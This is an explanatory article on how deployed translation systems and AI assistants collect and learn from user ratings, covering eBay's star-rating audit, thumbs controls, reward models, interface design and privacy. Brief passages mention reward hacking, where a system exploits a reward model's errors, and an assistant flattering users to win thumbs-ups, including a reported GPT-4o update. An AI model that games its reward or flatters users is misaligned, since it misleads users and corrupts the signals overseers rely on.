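# Learning from explicit user ratings of deployed machine translation and AI outputs

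## What user ratings are and what they can be used for

A user rating is a judgement that someone using a machine translation service or an AI assistant deliberately gives of one of its outputs, as stars, a thumbs up or down, or an emoji reaction. Companies collect these ratings to train better systems and to compare versions of a system.

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) uses star ratings that shoppers gave to machine-translated product titles on eBay's Spanish site. For example, the translated title of a car charger began "Coche Cargador Adaptador De Voltaje". When a shopper moved the mouse over it, the English original appeared, along with five stars and a request to rate the translation. A click on the fourth star gave eBay the original title, the translation and the number four. From this, eBay could tell that someone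 found the title fairly good, but not that "Coche Cargador" keeps the English word order, or what a better title would be.

Google's assistant, Gemini, shows two thumbs under an answer, labeled "Good response" and "Bad response". When a user clicks "Bad response", Google learns that the user disliked the answer. The problem could have been a wrong fact, a preachy tone or a refusal, and Google has to guess unless the user also picks a reason. It can use the surrounding conversation to guess, which it receives with the rating, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*.

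### Ratings, behaviour and paid judges

Companies also infer satisfaction from users' behaviour, such as a click on a translated title in search results, which is called an implicit signal. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) suggests counting it as a good sign when a user copies a translation and a bad sign when a user corrects one. For assistants, *UXBench* (2026) looks for users who complain, repeat their question in nearly the same words, or send their next message too soon to have read the answer. An emoji reaction is a rating because the user gives it on purpose, although some researchers class it as implicit feedback.

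Implicit signals are much more common than explicit ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations, while about 67% of conversations had follow-up messages that researchers could check for signs of satisfaction. Interpreting implicit signals takes guesswork, because a person who rephrases a question may be unhappy with the answer or may have thought of a better question.

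Paid annotators work from written criteria and typically choose the best of several outputs for the same prompt. Their judgments are careful, and much of the training of current assistants relies on them, which raises the question of why ratings from the public are worth collecting.

One reason to use user ratings is their low cost. Platforms don't pay users for them, and *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) points out that a bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than write one. Another reason is volume. At Cider Chat's rate, a service that gives ten million answers a day would still collect 60,000 thumbs ratings a day. The most interesting reason is that users have real tasks. Unlike an annotator judging an answer to somebody else's question, a user knows what the question was for,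 and perhaps whether the code ran. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) describes user feedback as contextual and potentially more representative. Unpaid volunteers, such as those who mark phrases as correct or incorrect in Google's *Check translations*, lack this context because they never needed the phrases translated.

### How a model learns from a score

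A rating covers only the output that the user saw, not the others that the system could have shown. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one arm finds out what that machine pays and nothing about the others. In translation, each possible output is an arm. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a twenty-word sentence, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10<sup>94</sup> possible translations, and the system tries only one of them.

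A translation or language model produces one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step assigns a probability to everything in its vocabulary. Engineers normally train it first on examples, which are either source sentences with human translations or passages of ordinary text. They adjust the model's parameters so that the word that came next in the example becomes more probable. This training needs many examples but no ratings.

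Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and needs no model answer. The model writes an output of its own, drawing words at random according to its probabilities, and receives a number, the reward. If the reward is better than expected, the training procedure makes that output more probable; if it is worse, less probable. For an input *x*, an output *ŷ* and parameters *θ*, the change is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \bigl(R(\hat{y},x)-b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)$$

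where *R* is the reward and *b* the expected reward, for instance the average of earlier ones. The last term is the direction in which the parameters must move to make *ŷ* more likely. The random drawing matters, because a model that always wrote its current favourite would never discover anything better. So does the earlier training on examples: without it nearly every draw would be gibberish, and the scores would have little to tell apart.

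Reinforcement learning needs rewards much faster than users provide ratings. Companies therefore often train a reward model, a second model that learns from the collected ratings to predict ratings for unrated outputs (older papers call it a "reward estimator"). It can score any number of candidate outputs. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), for example, the developers of production chatbots predict the probability of a thumbs-up and use it to help rank candidate answers. A reward model also makes errors, and a system trained on its scores will learn to exploit them. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

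### BLEU and TER

Most translation studies report two automatic scores, BLEU and TER (translation edit rate), which compare the machine's output with a human reference translation. BLEU counts how many of the output's words and sequences of up to four words also occur in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. TER is the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length, so lower is better.

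*Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov, 2018) gives an example in which the reference is "The crisis is over" and one system wrote "The crisis is above all". Ignoring punctuation, three of the system's five words match the reference, as do two of its four word pairs and one of its three triples. Correcting the sentence takes two edits and the reference has four words, so TER is 50%. Plain BLEU would be zero because no sequence of four words matches, so researchers smooth the formula when they score single sentences.

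Both scores fall when a correct translation differs from the reference. In the product data that Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues used, the reference for the German "Brenndauer: mindestens 40 Stunden" was "40 hour minimum burn time". The literal translation "burning time: at least 40 hours" is correct but scores badly.

With these scores Petrushkov and colleagues could put a figure on how little a rating conveys. They computed artificial feedback from reference translations and trained an English-to-Spanish system for e-commerce on it:

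| Feedback on the system's own translations | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 49.1 |
| Good or bad, for the whole sentence | 36.2 | 47.6 |
| Correct stretches marked | 38.8 | 44.5 |

Training on the human translations themselves added another 3.8 BLEU, while ratings of whole sentences added 0.6. Each rating helps only a little, so training needs many of them.

### Reliability and validity

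Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings of the same output agree, whether they come from different raters or the same one. Validity is the degree to which a rating measures what people take it to measure, such as translation quality. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is consistent but wrong.

Ratings that are consistently too high can still show which of two outputs is better, and this matters a lot for training. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with simulated raters. They first trained German-to-English and Chinese-to-English systems on transcripts of TED talks, then let them learn from scores alone, using BLEU against a hidden reference in place of user ratings. One pass over roughly 165,000 sentences raised the average sentence score by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese. They then distorted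 the ratings in three ways.

Rounding the scores to six levels did not reduce the systems' gain, and with only two levels, like a thumbs up or down, they still gained at least a point. The simulated harsh rater raised every score to a power, which lowers all the scores but keeps their order, and in most settings the systems kept at least 90% of their gain. Only a power of four hurt, because it shrinks a score of 0.3 to 0.008 and makes mediocre translations hard to tell from terrible ones. Disagreement among raters did the most harm. In real crowd ratings that the researchers examined, a translation with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from an individual. Noise of that size cut the gain by about 30%.

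These results are encouraging for learning from unreliable ratings, but they provide almost no evidence about invalid ones, because every simulated rater, however harsh or erratic, was judging the translation. A real shopper's stars may reflect the photograph, the product or a late delivery. Petrushkov and colleagues add that users of machine translation are usually not bilingual, so they can notice a clumsy sentence more easily than a fluent mistranslation. A system trained on such ratings could become more fluent without becoming more accurate. The gains also need qualifying, because the systems had already seen over 95% of the sentences in the rated set during their first training. On unseen talks, the improvement was 1.82 BLEU for German and 0.86 for Chinese.

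### Training signal or measure

A rating used for training enters the update above, directly or through a reward model, and changes what the system writes. A company can also use ratings to compare versions of the system without changing them. It counts the thumbs on each version and compares the results, ideally in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of two versions. Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, reserves both uses in *Is my data used for model training?*, where it lists training its models and analysing the effectiveness of its services.

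Random disagreement between raters is a nuisance in training, where most outputs have at most one rating, but it averages out in comparisons based on many ratings. With ten thousand independent ratings, an approval rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Collecting more ratings does not remove the bias caused by differences in who gives them. In *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft researchers used thumbs ratings from the company's Copilot assistant to see which work activities drew the most positive feedback. They worried that people who do one kind of task might be harsher critics than people who do another, so they had a language model judge separately whether each conversation had completed the user's task.

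A second measure of this kind matters more once a company also trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the system has learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering users, the number of thumbs-ups will rise even if its outputs are no better.

### From simulated users to thumbs

Facebook was testing a rating system for its translations in January 2015, according to The Next Web's *Facebook wants users to rate its translations* (2015). Most of the research on rating buttons came later, and researchers used simulated users. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, adapted a system trained on parliamentary proceedings to news commentary by reordering its candidate translations, with a single BLEU-based score per sentence as feedback. BLEU rose from 25.8 to 27.1, compared with 28.5 for a system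 trained on news translations. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the method to neural networks and gained 4.08 BLEU on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks when translating from French to English. The same year, Amazon and Heidelberg University ran a shared task (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) in which competing systems translated nearly 1.3 million snippets of German product text, one at a time, and received one score for each.

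The 2018 eBay study introduced feedback from real customers. Their star ratings proved too unreliable to improve translation, but clicks from product searches did help. The setting was also more realistic because the feedback concerned an older system than the one being trained, which makes this off-policy learning. Attention then moved to large language models. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers on learning from human feedback and found it still unclear how to collect and use that feedback without bias. Thumbs became the usual rating control in assistants, while some messaging apps used emoji reactions. Frik and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI named a reward signal based partly on thumbs ratings as one reason a GPT-4o update flattered users excessively.

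### The controls on offer in 2026

Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback, most commonly through thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. These 32 products almost always asked for complaints and much less often for praise.

Google Translate shows "Rate this translation" under its output. According to Google's *Submit Translate feedback*, users choose "Good translation" or "Poor translation", and those who choose "Poor translation" can select reasons such as unintended meaning, wrong gender and awkward phrasing. Users can also type in a better version. In 2014, Google launched a separate tool for such corrections, called Contribute. Slator's *Google Translate Shuts Down Contribute* reports that Google has since closed the tool and kept the ratings.

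The assistants differ mainly in what happens after a user clicks a rating button. Gemini users can add reasons and comments to a thumbs up or down. Trained reviewers look at the feedback, and Google keeps reviewed feedback and conversations for up to three years. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a ChatGPT response allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. It does not train on business customers' conversations by default, but a rating permits it to do so, and the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch the buttons off. Microsoft shows thumbs on Copilot's responses in its Microsoft 365 apps, then asks what the user liked or what went wrong. It also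 lets workplace administrators disable feedback. Some workplaces will therefore contribute no ratings, however much their staff use the assistant.

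## Choosing the question, the scale and the place for the rating

A company that adds a rating control to its service has to decide what to ask users to judge, which scale to use, where to put the control, whether to ask for a reason and what to store. It should decide early, because a later redesign makes old and new ratings hard to compare. The most detailed guidance comes from a study by Frik and colleagues with eBay, published in October 2026.

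After the 40 products had been inspected, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers, lawyers and privacy specialists, each evaluated three products against eleven criteria, such as how easily users could find the control. Finally, the researchers built a clickable prototype for four of eBay's AI features and watched 13 buyers and sellers use it over Zoom. Each participant watched a video of a feature and imagined that it had gone wrong in a particular way, such as by writing something offensive. They then thought aloud as they showed how they would report the problem to eBay.

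This method shows whether people can find and understand a control, but not whether their ratings are accurate, because nobody compared the ratings with the quality of the outputs. It also doesn't show how many people would choose to rate, since the researchers asked every participant for feedback and paid each of them $50. The participants were 36 to 70 years old, and five of the 13 used eBay's AI features less than once a year. eBay also had a stake in the work. It funded two of the four authors, employs the other two and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, although the outside researchers ran and analysed the user tests.

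### What the user is judging

Participants disagreed about what they were rating with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an AI output. Even when a feature had produced only one item, some thought they were rating that item and others thought they were rating the whole feature. When the output combined text with recommended listings, some thought they were rating only the listings. For example, a shopper might click thumbs-down because an assistant showed five irrelevant listings below a good summary. If the company attaches that rating to the summary and trains its system on it, it will penalize the system for writing a good summary.

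A label such as "Share feedback on image" reduces the confusion. For features with several parts, the researchers suggest putting separate, labelled thumbs close to each part. They have not fully tested this, and some of the eBay evaluators expected several sets of thumbs to be confusing too. Thumbs placed below all the parts are the clearest way to ask about the whole feature.

The user also needs a standard to judge by. Frik and colleagues advise against the labels "Helpful" and "Not helpful" because they could steer users towards their own convenience and away from problems such as bias. That advice suits a company that wants to hear about every kind of problem, but a company that wants to train on the ratings may do better with a narrow question its users can answer. For example, shoppers who cannot read a product's original title can judge whether the translation is easy to understand,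 but not whether it is accurate. The company can pay bilingual annotators to check accuracy.

Even when the question is clear, some users will answer a different one. Au (2026), in *Feedback mechanisms are terrible data sources*, draws on two decades of collecting product feedback, including usability studies in which people explained their negative ratings. Some disliked the look of a response. Others were angry at a different product, had read the scale backwards or had clicked by accident.

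Users may not use the thumbs to report serious problems. In Frik and colleagues' study, some participants whose scenario involved a harmful output or a technical fault skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it. The researchers therefore recommend a separate "Report a problem" option. A company that provides one has to count those reports together with the thumbs, or its worst outputs will appear to have few complaints.

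### Thumbs, stars or words

Most participants preferred thumbs to the alternatives. One complained that five stars had "too many shades of gray", and some evaluators also found stars too precise for the question. The opinions of 13 people are weak evidence, but Netflix ran a much larger test before it replaced its stars with thumbs in 2017. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that Netflix tried thumbs on hundreds of thousands of users and received 200% more ratings.

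A thumbs-up or thumbs-down contains less information than a star rating, so thumbs are the better choice only if they bring in enough extra ratings. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) estimates, using film ratings from the recommendation site MovieLens, that a five-point scale is better as long as it lowers the number of completed ratings by less than about 40%. At that break-even point, 60 five-point ratings are worth as much as 100 thumbs, so each is worth about 1.7 thumbs. In Netflix's test, stars brought in only 33 ratings for every 100 thumbs. Those 33 would be worth about 55 thumbs, so thumbs would be the better choice there.

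The switch from stars to thumbs changed the apparent purpose of rating as well as the number of levels. Netflix explains in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* that people knew stars from shopping and restaurant apps, where they review things for the benefit of others, but understood that thumbs teach the system their own tastes. This clearer purpose may account for some of the extra ratings. A five-point scale shown with an explanation of its purpose might lose fewer users, and a company with enough traffic can test this by showing each scale to a random half of its users.

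Less detailed ratings can still be useful for training. In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, translation systems improved even when the feedback had only two levels. A company that wants to track small changes in quality has more reason to keep five levels.

When most ratings are high, words may work better than stars. In *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023), most ratings of online meetings were four or five stars. In a small experiment, the paper replaced the stars with five labels: "Not Effective", "Somewhat Effective", "Effective", "Quite Effective" and "Very Effective". Four of the five are positive, so satisfied people have more options, and the ratings bunched less at the top. The response rate was 17.2% with words and 18.1% with stars, a difference well within chance. Translation and assistant ratings could benefit in the same way if most outputs are acceptable, although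 a wider spread does not prove that the ratings are more accurate.

### Where to put the control

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had rated its answers. Among those who had not, the most common reason, given by 35% of 78 people, was that they did not know they could.

The eBay study helps explain how people miss the option to rate. Users have trouble finding controls inside a menu. They also have trouble finding controls that appear only when they hover the mouse over an output, as eBay's stars did in 2018, or hold a finger on it. Every participant noticed thumbs placed directly below the output, and they noticed them faster there than above it because they read the screen from top to bottom. Some participants overlooked thumbs placed on top of a generated image because the icons blended into it. A text label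 next to the thumbs, especially in bold, made them easier to notice.

Placement also affects which outputs get ratings. If the thumbs come at the end of a long answer, readers who give up halfway never reach them, so most ratings come from people who found the answer worth finishing. Frik and colleagues recommend putting the thumbs below all the results, accepting that some users will not scroll that far.

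Differences between devices can be just as misleading. Some products in the inspection invited positive and negative feedback on their websites but only negative feedback on phones, and others offered no way to give feedback on phones. A company that compared approval on the two devices would then be measuring the difference in feedback options.

Companies' preference for complaints over praise also limits how they can use the ratings. Complaints are enough for finding faults, but to calculate an approval rate or collect good answers as training examples, a company needs to collect both and make them equally easy to give.

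### Asking for a reason

Engineers can't tell from a thumbs-down what to fix, and most users will not write an explanation. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 76% of respondents had used the thumbs and 29% had written a comment, even though the researchers had recruited them largely because they gave feedback. The comments users do write are often vague. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations. Of these, 38,992 contained feedback, some of it no more specific than "wrong".

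Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users of chatbots and concluded that people struggle to give good feedback partly because they cannot verify an answer or find it hard to explain what is wrong with it. They then built an interface with six aids for overcoming such barriers. Twenty people tried both this interface and ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with the aids. This suggests that an empty text box is part of the problem, though we can infer little from a study session about what people would do every day.

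Choosing from a list of ready-made reasons takes less effort. Frik and colleagues recommend listing six to eight, with "Other" at the end, and explicitly inviting users to choose all that apply, because most of their participants did not realise they could choose more than one. They also recommend keeping every reason and comment optional. A user who thinks an explanation is compulsory may close the form, and the company then loses the thumb rating too.

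The wording of the reasons determines what the counts mean. Evaluators found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Participants mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger rather than harassment or bullying, and those who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". The researchers eventually combined some of these categories. A low count for "unsafe" may mean either that the product is safe or that the label is badly worded.

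### How much detail helps a chatbot improve

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) compared thumbs-style ratings with more detailed feedback as training material in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. They used two Meta chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, which searched the internet before answering. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk asked the chatbots for help with tasks such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. After each answer, the worker marked it as satisfactory or not, described any problem in their own words and selected its source.

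The fault a worker chose determined the correction they made. A worker who blamed the search query typed a better one, and a worker who thought the chatbot had not used a helpful search result selected the relevant passage. For any other fault, the worker wrote a better answer. The researchers collected more than 14,000 conversations, trained versions of each chatbot on different kinds of feedback and had workers talk to these versions. The table gives the share of answers that these workers considered good.

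| Feedback used for training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments in the worker's own words | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Satisfactory or not | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better answers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Faults located and corrected | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Faults located and corrected, plus satisfactory or not | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Simple ratings did surprisingly well, helping SeeKeR more than answers that workers had written out in full, although the written answers helped BlenderBot 2 more. The results also depended on how the researchers used the ratings. The figures in the table come from Director, a method that estimates at each word whether the answer is heading towards a good or a bad rating. When the chatbot instead wrote several complete answers and a reward model picked the best, the shares were 36.1% and 53.7%. Combining ratings with information about where the faults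 lay worked best for both chatbots.

The comparison makes detailed feedback look better than it would be in a public service. Xu and colleagues paid workers to explain what was wrong with every unsatisfactory answer, and few volunteers would comment so often. They warn that asking for detail might put off real users, and suggest that lighter feedback may suit a public service better. The "reasons" in their experiment also came with a corrected query or passage, whereas a Gemini user who selects a reason supplies no correction. The experiment therefore supports offering reasons alongside thumbs, but doesn't show that a list of reasons alone would bring the same gain.

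The chatbots are now of historical interest, but feedback on an old system can still help to train a new one if the company has kept a record of what the feedback was about. Meta also used the corrections to help train BlenderBot 3, a model nearly 60 times as large as the ones the workers had corrected, and 64.8% of its answers were good. BlenderBot 3 learned from other conversations too, so nobody can say how much of this came from the feedback.

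### What to store with each rating

The following invented record shows what a translation app could store when a user rates an English translation of a German sentence about a battery.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Output number | 88213 | Links later clicks and comments to this output |
| Input | "Der Akku hält bis zu 12 Stunden." | Gives the task; for an assistant, this includes earlier messages |
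| Output | "The battery holds up to 12 hours." | Preserves the exact words the user judged |
| Version | German–English 41 | Separates ratings of different systems |
| How the system chose the output | Random draw, probability 0.60 | Lets engineers allow for what the old system tended to show |
| Rating request | Yes; chance of a request 1 in 10 | Distinguishes users who declined from users the app never asked |
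| Rating and reason | Thumbs down, "Awkward phrasing" | Records the judgement |
| Time | Shown 14:02:10, rated 14:02:31, 1 December 2026 | Places the rating before or after other changes |
| User | u-5e19 | Groups one person's ratings without using a name |
| Interface | Phone, layout 7 | Separates changes in quality from changes in design |
| Deletion date | 1 December 2027 | Enforces the promised storage period |

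The app should create such a record for every output it shows and leave the rating empty if none arrives. If it stores only rated outputs, analysts who see ten thumbs-downs can't tell whether the app had a hundred readers or a hundred thousand. The records without ratings also let analysts estimate response propensity, the probability that a user who sees an output rates it.

Companies easily forget to record how the system chose each output. Suppose the old system produced "holds up to 12 hours" with a probability of 0.60 and the better "lasts up to 12 hours" with a probability of 0.05. Users will rate the first version twelve times as often because they see it more. If the probabilities are recorded, engineers can give the rare ratings of "lasts" more weight when they train a new system. If the app always shows the system's most probable translation, the company should record that too,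 because the ratings then contain no information about the alternatives.

The app also needs to record whether it asked for the rating, and ideally it should select at random which users to ask. For example, according to Anthropic's *Data policies*, users of the company's coding tool, Claude Code, can set the frequency of its satisfaction survey as a probability between 0 and 1. Everyone can use permanent thumbs buttons without being asked, so the app should record those ratings separately from the ones it requested.

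Users may also want to withdraw a rating after they click. Several participants in Frik and colleagues' study could imagine wanting to take back feedback they had sent in anger, and most found the six seconds the prototype allowed long enough to do so. The app can use the output number to find and delete a withdrawn rating.

Anthropic removes user IDs from Claude ratings. This protects users' privacy, but unless a substitute code remains, it also makes it impossible to tell whether twenty complaints came from twenty people or one. A random code for each user, such as u-5e19, keeps that information. The record still isn't anonymous, because people put names, addresses and medical details into the texts they translate.

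### What to tell users about their conversation

Many participants in the eBay study expected a thumbs-down to send the output and the exchange that led to it. Only two mentioned that it might also include data they had not typed in, such as their location or purchase history. But under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, if someone has switched off the saving of their activity and then submits feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. A complaint about a recipe could therefore send Google a medical question from the previous evening. Deleting one's activity afterwards does not delete the chats that human reviewers have seen.

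Most of the products Frik and colleagues examined did not explain what happens to feedback. Those with a privacy notice usually displayed it only after the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and some had already sent the rating by then. Links to further information typically led to long policies about the whole product.

Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, written for its research tool Gemini Notebook, is closer to what the researchers recommend. It deals specifically with feedback and lists what users send with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, including prompts, uploaded sources and the tool's outputs. It also covers human review, the storage period and the exclusion of work and school accounts from review and training.

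A company can also collect less. When Claude Code asks how a session is going, Anthropic records only the number the user chooses, not the conversation, and does not train on the rating. Such ratings are enough to compare satisfaction between versions, but they cannot teach a model which answer was good. After a thumbs-down in its Playground, a testing page for developers, OpenAI offers the option to share the conversation up to that point. A consumer app could likewise record the rating immediately, then ask permission to keep the text. It would receive fewer complete records, but users would have agreed to share each one.

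The request has to be short, because some of the eBay participants admitted they probably wouldn't read a privacy notice in real life. For the battery translation, it could read: "May we keep your text and this translation for a year to improve our service? Our staff may read them, but won't see your name." An assistant would also have to tell users how much of the conversation it would keep, and let them see that part before they agree.

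## Checking whether the ratings measure quality

A company can check its users' ratings by having experts rate some of the same outputs and comparing the two sets. eBay did this with the star ratings of its translated product titles and found no relationship between the shoppers' stars and the experts'. The check has four steps:

1. Draw a balanced sample, with equal numbers of outputs at each rating level. A random sample would consist mostly of highly rated outputs and contain too few low ratings to learn from.
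2. Ask at least three experts to rate every output in the sample. For translations, they must know both languages. They should work separately and blind, meaning that they don't see the users' ratings.
3. Measure how well the experts agree with each other.
4. Compare the experts' average rating of each output with the users' average.

The same steps work for thumbs on an assistant's answers, but the experts then need to know the subject and see the earlier conversation.

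A balanced sample gives low ratings more weight than they have in the whole service, so percentages from it need adjusting. Suppose experts agree with 80% of five-star ratings and 20% of one-star ratings. In a sample with equal numbers of both, they would agree with 50% of the ratings. If 90% of the service's ratings are five stars and 10% are one star, they would agree with 74% of all ratings.

### The eBay audit

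eBay had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles translated from English to Spanish. Where several shoppers had rated the same title, Kreutzer and colleagues used the average. More than half of the titles, 40,064, had five stars.

Three bilingual experts then rated a balanced sample of 1,000 titles from one to five stars. They saw both the original and the translation, and unlike the shoppers, they had written instructions to judge accuracy first. A translation that contained all the information could get four stars even if its grammar was poor, but only a fluent one could get five.

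The experts barely agreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.12. The experts' average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (-0.05).

### Fleiss' kappa

Raters who choose stars at random will sometimes choose the same number. Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often raters match than they would by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}$$

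Here *P̄* is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and *P̄<sub>e</sub>* is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The following invented example has five titles and three experts.

| Title | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Experts' average | Users' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 | 1.0 |
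| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 5.0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 | 4.5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 4.0 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 3.0 |

Three experts make three pairs. All three pairs match on title B, and one pair matches on each of the other titles, so 7 of the 15 pairs match and *P̄* is 0.467. The experts gave two fives, five fours, four threes, three twos and a single one. Two ratings drawn at random from that mix would match with probability

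$$\bar P_e=\frac{2^2+5^2+4^2+3^2+1^2}{15^2}=0.244$$

Kappa is therefore (0.467 − 0.244) / (1 − 0.244), or 0.29.

Kappa is low here even though these experts never differ by more than one star and put the titles in nearly the same order. It counts only exact matches, so a four and a five count as much of a disagreement as a one and a five. Ratings on a star scale can therefore have a low kappa despite a good deal of useful agreement.

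Real annotators show the same effect. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), outside annotators judged conversations between users and recommendation systems. On measures that require exact agreement, their reliability was close to zero for most questions, because some annotators were consistently stricter than others. They agreed moderately on which conversations were better when the measures allowed for differences in strictness.

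eBay's experts agreed much less than the invented ones. If they used all five star levels equally often, two of them would give the same rating 20% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.12 means that they did so about 30% of the time.

### Spearman's correlation

To compare users with experts, eBay used Spearman's correlation, which ignores the size of the ratings and looks only at their order. It is 1 if both groups rank the titles identically, -1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It therefore doesn't matter if shoppers are more generous than experts. Without ties, the formula is

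$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of titles and *d* is the difference between a title's two ranks.

In the example, the experts rank the titles A, B, C, D, E and the users rank them B, C, D, E, A. Title A drops four places and each of the others rises one, so the sum of the squared differences is 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20. The correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0, even though the users and experts put B, C, D and E in the same order. With only five titles, one strange rating can cancel out the agreement on the rest, so an audit needs hundreds of titles.

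With eBay's 1,000 titles, the margin of error is about 0.06. The true correlation was therefore probably between -0.11 and 0.01.

### How much the experts' disagreement matters

If the experts disagree, even perfect user ratings cannot match their average very closely. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the standard formulas for calculating the limit. They express reliability as a number from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for ratings without random error. If one expert has a reliability of *R*<sub>1</sub>, the average of *k* experts has a reliability of

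$$R_k=\frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

and the highest correlation that users can reach with that average is

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{R_{\text{users}}\times R_k}$$

If we take eBay's kappa of 0.12 as a rough value for *R*<sub>1</sub>, the average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.29. Perfect user ratings would then correlate with that average at no more than √0.29, or 0.54. The real limit was probably higher, because kappa counts near misses as full disagreements.

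Shoppers' ratings also contain random errors, and most titles had only one rating. If a shopper's rating was no more reliable than an expert's, the limit falls to √(0.12 × 0.29), or 0.19. A correlation of that size would be easy to detect with a sample of 1,000 titles. Random disagreement among the experts therefore cannot by itself explain eBay's result. Either the shoppers' stars were almost entirely random, or they measured something other than what the experts were judging.

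### Asking experts whether they agree with the users

eBay also tried an easier task. Three other annotators saw a balanced sample of 2,000 user ratings and marked each one "Agree" or "Disagree". Their instructions explained that shoppers had no definition of the stars, and asked them to apply common sense and to focus on accuracy rather than fluency. By majority vote, they agreed with 42.3% of the ratings.

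The annotators' kappa was 0.45, much higher than the 0.12 for star ratings, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because there are fewer ways to disagree on a yes-or-no question. With about 42% "Agree" answers, two annotators would match 51% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.45 means they matched about 73% of the time. A company whose experts cannot agree on stars can therefore still get fairly consistent answers by asking them a yes-or-no question. The drawback is that the annotators see the shopper's rating, and five stars may make a translation look better to them.

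The annotators tended to agree with high ratings and disagree with low ones. Meaningless ratings could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that the high ratings are trustworthy. If the annotators thought that nearly every title deserved four or five stars, and a fifth of the sample came from each star level, they would accept about 40% of the ratings even if the shoppers had clicked at random. They actually accepted 42.3%.

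If nearly all the titles were good, that would also help to explain the blind ratings. The experts would have been judging small differences in quality, which makes agreement and correlation harder to achieve. Kreutzer and colleagues don't report how many titles received each number of stars from the experts. That count would settle the point, and an audit should always include it.

One of their examples suggests the experts may also have been too generous. eBay translated the English title "BEAN BUSH THREE COLOURS: YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP" as "Bean Bush tres colores: Amarillo Berggold, púrpura y verde Top Crop King". Users gave the translation one star. The experts' average was 4.66, so two of them gave it five stars and the third gave it four, and the other annotators marked the users' rating as wrong. But the translation leaves "Bean Bush" in English, so a shopper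 who reads only Spanish would not learn from the title that the packet contains beans. It also moves "King" from the purple variety to the green one. Under the experts' instructions, a title that leaves important information untranslated should get two stars, so the users' rating seems closer to correct than the experts'.

### Why users and experts might disagree

Kreutzer and colleagues suggest several other influences on the shoppers' star ratings. eBay had stored too little information with each rating to separate most of these influences, but a company that keeps more detailed records can test each one.

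| Possible influence | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The product or its photograph | Compare ratings of the same listing before and after its translation changes |
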